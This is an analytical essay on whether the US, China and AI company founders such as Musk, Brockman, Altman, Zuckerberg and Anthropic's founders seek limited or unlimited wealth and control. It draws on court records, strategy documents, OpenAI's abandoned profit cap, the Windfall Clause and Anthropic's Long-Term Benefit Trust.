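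Several critics responded to Kang and colleagues in *International Security*, which had published their work. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. Another letter points out that even if China's aims have stayed the same, it has become more willing to take risks as it has grown stronger, as its clashes with neighbours show. Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had already argued that its statements at least show what it wants its own people to believe, but the government may not believe what it teaches them.

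Peaceful language is weak evidence of limited aims because ambitious states use it too. A reader of Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* recalled that Imperial Japan had promised Asia shared prosperity. Suppose a state with limited aims would deny seeking dominance 95% of the time, and one with unlimited aims 90% of the time. An observer who thought the two equally likely would be only 51% confident after a denial that the state's aims were limited. Pekingnology makes a better argument, which is that teaching citizens that China never seeks hegemony makes it more embarrassing for the government to seek hegemony later.

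It is just as easy to overestimate a state's ambitions. Minran Liu, in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, observes that people who already expect Chinese expansion can count even China's fear of containment as evidence for it. He asks them what would change their minds. Border concessions made now, while China is strong, should count heavily against that expectation.

Neither reading makes China resource-hungry in the strict sense. If Kang and colleagues are right, it wants few territories, though one is Taiwan, whose 23 million people mostly don't want to be ruled from Beijing. If Doshi is right, China wants to come first, which requires having more than the United States. That could take a small share or a huge one, depending on how much the United States has, and the two countries can't both come first.

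China's documents on AI fit both accounts. In 2017 its government set a goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. Chan (2026), in *The Defensive Aggressor*, explains the emphasis on AI in the latest five-year plan as insurance against American export controls. She grants that such policies look aggressive from abroad. An AI industry that foreigners can't cut off could also lead the world, so we can't tell from the plan alone whether China wants security from such cutoffs or world leadership.

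### Why the United States wants dominance in AI

American officials speak more openly. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In a quotation at the front of the plan, Trump called unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative.

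On paper, then, dominance is a means to other ends, including safety and wealth. Trump's executive order of January 2025 promised to sustain it "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". But neither document specifies how large a lead would be enough.

Decisions in which safety and wealth conflict are better evidence of what a state wants. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were far better than those it could previously export there, in return for 25% of the revenue. The sale suggests that the government did not value its lead above everything. Alternatively, it may have been another way to seek dominance, since some officials had argued that selling China good but not the best chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Chan notes that the administration also tightened other export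 controls. This record fits a government that has several goals and has not decided how to rank them.

Later strategy documents are milder. In the National Security Strategy, published on 4 December 2025, the administration rejected global domination as an American goal, but it still wanted American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward", and it promised to stop others from dominating. Chinese think tanks responded within hours (Li, 2026). Later that month, the Pentagon said in its annual report on China's military that Washington did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China. In *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*, a commentary in the state-owned China Daily, Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao (2025) complained that the report portrayed China as an unstoppable threat.

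By contrast, in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for military dominance in AI. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what their makers intend. This makes sense if he thought falling behind China was the main danger, but less sense if the aim was safety from every threat, since an unreliable weapon also endangers its owner.

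Kang and colleagues contrast China's modest language with American talk of primacy. The United States would appear to want more by their method, but a comparison of texts partly measures how freely each government boasts. American politicians compete for votes by promising to be first, while Chinese officials work under censorship and have long had instructions to sound unthreatening.

The talks between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 reveal little about how much of AI's wealth each state would try to keep, because the guardrails discussed there concern how states use AI. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details, and the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep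 humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement released after the talks. A state with unlimited aims could have agreed as easily as a modest one, since neither side conceded weapons, chips or inspection rights, and even a dictator with unlimited aims would want his machines to obey him.

### The four tests in Washington and Beijing

The four tests from the theory of unlimited goals are a somewhat better guide than speeches to what states want. The safety test gives mild evidence that the United States has unlimited goals. The country is protected by two oceans, weak neighbours and a nuclear force that no rival could destroy in a first strike, yet its government still calls for unchallenged dominance. Officials could reply that a rival's lead in AI might end that security within a few years. For China, the Soviet collapse removed the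 main threat on its longest land border, and its military then grew enormously. But its defence budget of nearly $300 billion is still less than 2% of its output, and it faces American forces nearby and American arms in Taiwan. Chan describes a security dilemma there. So neither country has yet felt as safe from the other as the test requires.

Greenland is the best case for the substitute test on the American side. The existing treaty offered most of the military access that Trump said he needed, but he still wanted ownership, though he settled, at least for a time, for talks about something less. China could in principle buy American chips instead of building its own chip industry, but when Washington offered the H200, Beijing at first held back its companies' purchases. This is weak evidence of ambition, because the United States had cut China off before and could do so again. If Kang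 and colleagues are right that Beijing would want Taiwan even without its factories or its location, no offer of chips or trade would replace it.

The marginal-unit test, which considers what a government would do with one more billion dollars, gives a mixed result for the United States. Trump wants a far larger military budget, and part of the new money would go to a missile shield, which protects American cities but would also make it safer to strike first. China is adding nuclear warheads quickly, and some of them may be there to ensure that enough would survive an American attack, which is a limited purpose. China is also building landing ships, which are harder to explain that way. They suit an invasion of Taiwan but are of little use for ruling the world. Public budgets reveal less about AI, because companies in both countries do much of the spending and have their own reasons for it.

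The control test concerns what the two governments share. The Action Plan proposes exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, partly to keep them from turning to rivals. Countries that accept get useful technology but depend on Washington for upgrades. Chinese companies give away many of their best models in a form that anyone can run and alter, which leaves them little control over the copies. But the companies have commercial reasons for this, and Beijing could stop them. Where the Chinese state itself pays, it usually wants something back. Kang and colleagues say that it uses the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of foreign infrastructure projects, to win support for its claims, especially over Taiwan. This is influence for a narrow purpose. A government that gave smaller countries enough computing power to run advanced AI, with no way to switch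 it off from abroad, would be giving up far more control.

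## Court records, filings and mission statements: the founders of AI companies

We know governments' aims mostly from speeches and plans, but a lawsuit has made some AI founders' private writing public. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. In 2024 he sued it and two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for turning it into a profit-making business. Both sides had to hand over emails, text messages and notes, and the founders testified under oath in spring 2026. People who write for themselves have no audience to impress, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution, so this evidence is a better guide to the founders' motives than speeches are.

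However, lawyers chose which parts to quote. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman had kept a journal since 2010 and that Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of it. Suppose a founder who cares mostly about money mentions getting rich in 5% of his journal entries, and one who cares mostly about his mission does so in 1%. Over 300 entries, the first is almost certain to write at least one such line and the second has a 95% chance, so a single quotation hardly distinguishes them. A count of such lines would distinguish them, since the first founder would write about 15 and the second about three, but lawyers have little reason to supply one.

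### Brockman's billion dollars

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed, and they were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in his journal that this was their only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the entry to September 2017, while Sherwood News dates it to 21 August 2018. The 2018 date must be wrong, because Brockman was still deciding whether to accept Musk's terms when he wrote the entry, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

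In another entry, quoted at length in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the non-profit, because if they set up a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He was worried about making a promise he might break. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* leaves out the condition and reports that he called the commitment "a lie", which sounds worse. But Brockman also wrote that they wanted Musk out, and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company.

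In May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He said that in 2017, when he was choosing between Musk's terms and a separate company, he had thought, "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good." Musk's lawyer asked several times why he had not given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's non-profit (Miami Herald, *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*). Brockman replied that people had built the company's value with "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left. The judge said Brockman "hasn't really answered the question". In an earlier deposition, he had said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "definitely mattered" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*, 2026).

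Brockman named a sum that would be enough and then received thirty times as much, which is rare. He may be like the millionaires in Donnelly and colleagues' surveys, who tended to want a multiple of whatever they had. But a satiable person might also keep the money. For someone who starts with $10 million and has a relative risk aversion of 2, reaching $1 billion provides 99% of the gain in utility from reaching $30 billion. Giving the other $29 billion to the non-profit would also have added only about 15% to its shares, which were worth about $200 billion. We would learn more about whether he is satiable from what he would risk to get another $30 billion.

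His modest target may also have had large consequences. In September 2017 Brockman and another founder, Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk and Altman an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. They admitted that the idea of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They wrote that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. So people who would be content with a tiny share of AI's wealth may let someone else control the technology to get that share.

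### Who would control OpenAI

Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the new company. OpenAI says Musk claimed that he didn't care about the equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. It says he also wanted full control because not having it had hurt him in the past.

In an email that September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. The board would then grow to perhaps sixteen, which would reduce his influence to 25%, his "min comfort level". But under his proposal, each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so two of Musk's four appointees could stop the board from growing.

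According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Signing would have been evidence that he meant it, since he would have lost much by signing only if he intended to keep control. Altman also recalled Musk suggesting that control might pass to his children when he died. Altman was a defendant and runs a rival company, so his word alone is weak evidence.

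The 2017 email from Sutskever and Brockman is stronger evidence, because they wrote it years before the lawsuit, while they still hoped to work with Musk. They told him he had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They feared he would keep that control as the company approached artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can), even if he did not intend to at the time. They also could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and complained that his reasons kept changing.

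Musk ended the talks that day. He said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to staying, and told them to continue as a non-profit or do something on their own. He later declined shares in its for-profit arm and asked the court to award any damages to the non-profit, not to him. This suggests that he did not want to make money from OpenAI. He may have wanted control, though, since he bid $97 billion for OpenAI in 2025.

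The court never decided whose account of these motives was right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jurors answered only questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

### Where money and votes come apart

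Musk has said that he wants votes more than pay. In January 2024 he wrote that he would rather develop AI and robots outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes, which he considered enough to be influential but not so much that others couldn't overrule him. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could raise his share of the votes to roughly that level if the company reached a value of $8.5 trillion and met other targets. Shortly before the vote, he told investors that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it.

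Musk had named the same 25% in his OpenAI email. A quarter of the votes, which would mean he could be outvoted, is a limited want, but he has taken much more where he could. SpaceX merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public that year, he held 85.1% of its votes, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). Fortune (2026) valued his shares at about $700 billion of an expected $1.75 trillion, so he had about 40% of the value and more than twice that share of the votes.

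Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their shares during their lives, largely through an organisation they control. The next year the company, then called Facebook, proposed a class of non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his wealth and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan in 2017. He said the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for at least 20 years.

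Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing, they also hold, through a holding company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. They can give away the pledged equity without losing that vote. A trust elects most of the board, and the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

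Altman has almost the opposite arrangement. He testified that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and former directors testified that they had acted because of his record on "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". But employees protested and he was back within five days, so his power seems to depend partly on employees' loyalty.

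Founders often defend such control as a way to protect a mission from investors. The argument is serious, because investors who bought shares for profit could replace a founder who delayed a dangerous product, and most founders of ordinary start-ups do eventually lose the top job. Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders could spend years on safety research that shareholders would have cut. But the same votes would also protect a founder who dropped the mission or was wrong about how to achieve it.

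A founder who wants control only to protect a mission should be willing to accept limits on himself as well as on investors. Anthropic's founders have accepted some limits, since they have given up choosing most of the board and would lose their special vote if nearly all of them left. Musk's reported refusal to put his promise in a contract suggests he was less willing to be bound. Zuckerberg's voting shares have no expiry date, and his majority of the votes lets him choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

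### Missions without an end

SpaceX mentions Mars 63 times in its prospectus, Fortune (2026) reports, and argues that living on a single planet exposes humanity to threats that could wipe it out. Its board has granted Musk a billion more shares, potentially worth $600 billion or more. To receive all of them, he must raise SpaceX's value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people. A million is a definite number, so the mission could have an end. But a disaster that struck the whole solar system would kill the colonists too, so someone persuaded by SpaceX's argument might also want settlements around other stars.

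The $80 billion that Musk reportedly wanted in 2017 is about a ninth of what his SpaceX stake was worth in 2026. He may have come to want more as he grew richer, or the $80 billion estimate may have been far too low, since it comes to only $80,000 per colonist. The reward is harder to explain as a means of reaching Mars, because he would receive the full amount only after the city there existed. He may have further plans for the money or the votes, or SpaceX may have wanted to convince investors that it was serious.

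Another 300 million shares depend partly on data centres in space with a capacity of 100 terawatts, about five times the power that humanity uses today. Some people in the AI industry want energy use to rise without limit. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, using the name Beff Jezos, helped start a movement called *effective accelerationism*. Verdon, who later founded the AI chip company Extropic, wrote with a co-author that civilisation should capture and use energy on an ever larger scale. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among his "patron saints" and proposed raising everyone's energy use to the American level, then multiplying it by a thousand.

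Humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 3% a year, or in 44 years if it doubled every year. An accelerationist who valued every watt equally would then need other stars, and would get only 1% of the possible value from 1% of the galaxy. But accelerationists often measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Someone who valued each tenfold increase equally would get about 92% of the possible gain from 1% of the galaxy's starlight. Verdon's aim also doesn't require him to own any of the energy, as long as somebody uses it, so it would bring him into conflict mainly with people who wanted to leave stars alone.

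Anthropic says its purpose is to help the world make a safe transition through transformative AI. A transition has an end, but the company has a good deal of freedom to decide when that end has come. A reachable mission limits a founder's demands only if the founder is willing to stop, and organisations that reach their goals often find new ones. The American charity now called March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, and it turned to birth defects a few years after a vaccine arrived in 1955. By contrast, the retail billionaire Chuck Feeney decided that his foundation would spend everything and close, which it did in 2020 after giving away about $8 billion.

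Founders may have other uses for a grand mission. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) describes AGI as a tool for attracting investment, customers and staff. In 2017 Musk said that OpenAI's founders must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and the next year Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". In the same email he wrote that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost recruits, which suggests that the mission was a large part of why people joined. A mission that attracts staff can still restrain a founder, because people who accepted lower pay for it may leave if he abandons it.

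Spending is better evidence of whether a founder believes in the mission. SpaceX says it will use some of the money from its share sale for the Moon and Mars, but a company selling shares has reason to say so. Brockman's private notes from November 2017 are more convincing. Brockman recorded Zilis's view that Musk would not risk his own money on OpenAI because Musk was "not going to give up on mars". Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really believed AGI would come first and change everything. Musk eventually gave OpenAI about $38 million of the $1 billion he had pledged. If Zilis was right, Mars affected where Musk put his money even when he was dealing with colleagues rather than investors and the alternative was a cause he considered urgent.

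### What the founders did when they had a choice

The four tests from the theory of unlimited goals can be applied to all of these founders, although the evidence is uneven.

| Founder | Wants less once secure? | Lets someone else hold it? | Use of extra resources | Control kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | No, he sought more votes as the world's richest man | Reportedly refused a binding limit in 2017 | Rockets, AI and politics | 85% of SpaceX's votes before its share sale |
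| Brockman | No sign of it at 30 times his target | Did not give the $29 billion to the non-profit | Mostly unsold shares, some politics | Little through his shares |
| Altman | Unclear, with no direct stake | Returned after the board dismissed him | Other investments and some gifts | No controlling votes, but loyal staff |
| Zuckerberg | No, he planned to keep control for decades | No comparable offer | AI at Meta, and science through his philanthropy | About 61% of Meta's votes |
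| Anthropic's founders | Too early to tell | Partly, since a trust elects most of the board | 80% of their equity pledged to charity | 50.1% of most votes |

The first column is the least reliable. All these people have more than enough money to be personally safe, but some of them fear that a rival will build dangerous AI first. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2017 that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". A founder with that fear won't feel secure however rich he is, and may want control even if he would be happy with a modest life. The fear also gives him a convenient justification for what he already wanted to do.

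Political spending is informative because it buys influence over people outside the company. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American elections, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a group supporting President Trump in 2025. These sums are small fractions of their fortunes. Both men have businesses that government decisions could help or ruin, so they may have sought political influence partly to protect those businesses.

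Altman's record shows why it would be unfair to judge founders by their shares alone. He has no equity in OpenAI, which could be costing him billions and suggests that he is less interested in money than Brockman was. But he was already rich from other investments, and leading OpenAI gives him influence that few shareholders have. He seems more like the other founders in wanting control, since he fought to return as head of the company after the board lawfully removed him. His supporters could reply that most of the staff wanted him back and that the company might have collapsed without him.

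Anthropic's founders will face an informative choice sooner than the other founders. Their shares became easy to sell when the company went public in November 2026, so they can now start giving away the 80%. If they give it to charities they don't run, they will give up both the money and control over how it is used. They will still have their special vote. They could test their own case for it by offering to transfer it to an independent body with the same mission, once they found one they trusted.

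## Company charters: attempts to cap what an AI company takes

A company can write a rule into its own documents that limits what its owners may take. This goes further than a founder's pledge to give away shares, which leaves the company free to earn as much as it can. OpenAI adopted such a rule in 2019, when its non-profit set up a for-profit arm, and dropped it in 2025.

### A hundred times the investment

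OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and wanted to raise the money without putting investors ahead of its mission, so it created what it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a limit agreed with each of them in advance, and any returns beyond that belonged to the non-profit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

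Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. TechCrunch used this example when it reported complaints that the company was "limited" in name only, and thought that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have worked as well. OpenAI answered that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. The complaint would be fair if OpenAI became an ordinary successful start-up, since very few investments return a hundredfold. But if it came to produce much of the world's output, the same cap would leave investors with a tiny share.

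Once the investor has received $1 billion, a further dollar of profit is worth nothing to them. The investor is satiated at that amount, which changes their attitude to risk. Suppose they value every dollar below the cap equally. The company can take a safe course that pays the investor a guaranteed sum, or try for ten times as much and pay nothing if it fails.

| Certain payout | Chance of success needed to prefer the attempt, without a cap | The same, with a $1 billion cap |
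|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 10% |
| $100 million | 10% | 10% |
| $200 million | 10% | 20% |
| $500 million | 10% | 50% |
| $900 million | 10% | 90% |

At $1 billion, no gamble can make the investor better off. But at $100 million or less, the cap doesn't affect the decision whether to gamble, so it would not have stopped early investors from backing a reckless race for the lead.

The cap also gave the non-profit a financial reason to gamble. If this investor held the only capped claim and the company took the certain $500 million, the non-profit would get nothing. If the company tried for $5 billion and succeeded, the non-profit would get $4 billion. A non-profit that cared only about money would therefore favour the attempt, however small the chance of success. OpenAI relied on the non-profit's duty to its mission to prevent such gambles. Only directors with no financial stake could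 vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

So the rule limited what an investor could collect on one investment, but it didn't make the investor or the company content with a limited amount. The investor could put the $1 billion into a rival with no cap, or back into OpenAI under a new cap. The company could keep earning for a non-profit whose mission, to benefit all of humanity, could use any amount of money. And because each cap was a multiple of the money invested, the total that investors could take would rise as OpenAI raised more.

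### From a hundredfold to no limit

OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft was not part of the first round, so that round's hundredfold limit did not apply to it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor concerned. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investments.

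In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged. If the increases compounded, the limit on a $10 million first-round investment would go from $1 billion in 2025 to about $2.5 billion in 2030 and $95 billion in 2050. An investor who had reached the limit would still have a reason to want more profit if the company could hold the money back until the limit rose. Even a rising cap could limit investors' returns if AI made the economy grow much faster. If output doubled every year, after ten years the cap would be six times as high and the economy about a thousand times as large.

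On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would drop the caps and that everyone would have ordinary stock instead. It had planned to free the business from the non-profit's control, but left the non-profit in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

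OpenAI completed this *recapitalization*, an exchange of old claims for new ones, in October 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at about $130 billion. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* puts that stake at 26%. The foundation also gained a right to more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. Fortune reports that Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion. By June 2026, OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, as Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

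### Competition, capital or the owners' wishes

Altman's explanation for removing the cap was competition, which makes more sense if he was thinking of investors' alternatives. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) notes that Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a form that puts no limit on what investors can make. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival will want a better deal from OpenAI. Competition for AI profits is by itself a weak reason to remove a cap, because investors in any one company are less likely to reach their limit if many companies share the profits.

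The evidence for the need for capital is more direct. Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, half of it conditional on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap. Investors in an earlier round had given the company two years to restructure.

However, OpenAI could refuse some of what investors wanted. O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, quote Altman as saying that fundraising might be easier for a "fully normal company", but that the new structure was more than good enough. He said he was happy to do without investors who didn't care about the mission. OpenAI thus resisted investors on who controls the company, or let the attorneys general resist them, but gave way on how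 much its owners could take.

OpenAI gave uncapped stock even to investors whose money it had received years before. If it had needed only new money, it could have lifted the cap for new investors alone. Microsoft's $13 billion investment had become a stake worth ten times as much. A cap of nine times the investment, the highest single-digit multiple, would have limited Microsoft to $117 billion, though its actual cap may have been higher. Microsoft also had a strong negotiating position because OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure.

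The need for capital therefore best explains why OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, and the existing owners' wishes help explain why it dropped the cap for everyone. Competition mattered mainly because it made staying at the frontier so expensive. Firms can often survive without maximizing profit, and a laboratory willing to fall behind might have kept the cap. OpenAI wasn't willing to fall behind, so it had to satisfy whoever could supply the money.

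OpenAI still uses caps where they suit its investors. It pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and in 2026 the two companies agreed to cap the total, which leaves more for other parties. Reuters (2026) relayed a report that the cap could help OpenAI make a stronger case to investors before a listing.

### What the foundation gained and lost

Taylor argues that the foundation now benefits from all of OpenAI's growth and can obtain large resources before AGI arrives. Under the caps, it might have waited decades for a surplus that never came. The timing matters because the foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, and spending on resilience is most useful before the dangers arrive.

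Whether the exchange was good depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. If, for illustration, the capped claims totaled $1 trillion and investors had to be paid in full first, the non-profit would get nothing until they had received the whole $1 trillion.

| Total value shared out | Foundation's part under the caps | Foundation's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
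| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The foundation does better with the stake if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if OpenAI owns a large part of a far richer world. In the last row, the other owners take $74 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The caps were designed for that case, and Altman's remark about many great AGI companies implies that he now considers it less likely. But if it is unlikely, keeping a cap for that case alone would have cost investors very little.

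Critics doubt that the foundation will use its position for the public. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Axios that keeping the non-profit in charge preserved an arrangement that had already failed, since OpenAI had put speed ahead of safety. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) stress that California's approval came with binding conditions and that the state's attorney general is still investigating the company. They add that the foundation's power over the board comes from a special share, so it could sell its whole 26% stake and keep control. Selling would remove the financial interest that might tempt the foundation to favour growth, but it is not required to sell.

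We can infer little from the foundation's spending so far. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which shows that it made about $41 million in grants during 2025 and ended the year with about $167 billion in assets. It had started the year with only $14 million and received its stake in October.

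### A promise to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a commitment, before any of them has a serious prospect of extraordinary profits, to give away part of any they make. The clause would not cap owners' returns. The portion given away would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

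| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Even a company whose profits equalled world output would keep 53% of them.

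O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause so that a signatory would always gain by earning more, because a company with nothing further to gain would look for ways around it. They also wanted signatories to stay competitive with companies that hadn't signed. The clause therefore changes who receives the money but barely limits how much a company seeks. Suppose a company that cares only about the profit it keeps can either have 10% of world output for certain or gamble on getting 20% or nothing. It would gamble at any chance of success above 50% without the clause, and above 62% with it.

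The promise is cheap for a company that signs early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that if a company has a 1% chance of making the $5 trillion profit and would then owe $488 billion every year, the expected cost today is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Once the payments came due, however, escaping them would be worth about $5 trillion at the same 10% discount rate. OpenAI's investors likewise accepted caps when a hundredfold return looked remote, and got them removed after the company had become very valuable.

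O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms will use loopholes or creative accounting, and they leave the design of monitoring and enforcement to later work. How easily a company could undo its promise would depend on that design. They accept that taxation might be better overall. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue.

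### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust affects who makes the company's decisions, but it doesn't limit profit or decide who receives it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock has no economic rights, and the company intends the trustees to have no financial interest in its success. The four current trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a global health charity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

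As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has more legal room to forgo profit than an ordinary company. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that obligation. But Anthropic has wide freedom to judge whether it is benefiting society, and another scholar, Sarah Kreps, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

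No rule requires the trust to stop Anthropic from growing past a certain size. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic is unwilling to slow development unless the whole industry does, and predicts that it will lose to its rivals if its AI doesn't help to build better AI.

Anthropic has separately put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before its listing, that stake was worth about $75 billion. Like the OpenAI Foundation's stake, it is a fixed share of whatever the company becomes worth, so it gives the company no reason to stop growing.

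The trust's power has no expiry date, but other people can override it. In October 2026, before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that turning the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any way around the trust's consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Reuters journalists report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that even if the trust's stock passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

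Founders and employees also own ordinary shares, so the people who can overrule the trust might profit from removing a restraint that became expensive, although the founders have promised most of their shares to charity. A limit should be harder to remove if removal requires the consent of someone who would lose by it, such as a charity entitled to everything above the cap. OpenAI's non-profit had that right but accepted a 26% stake instead, and its directors also sit on the company's board.
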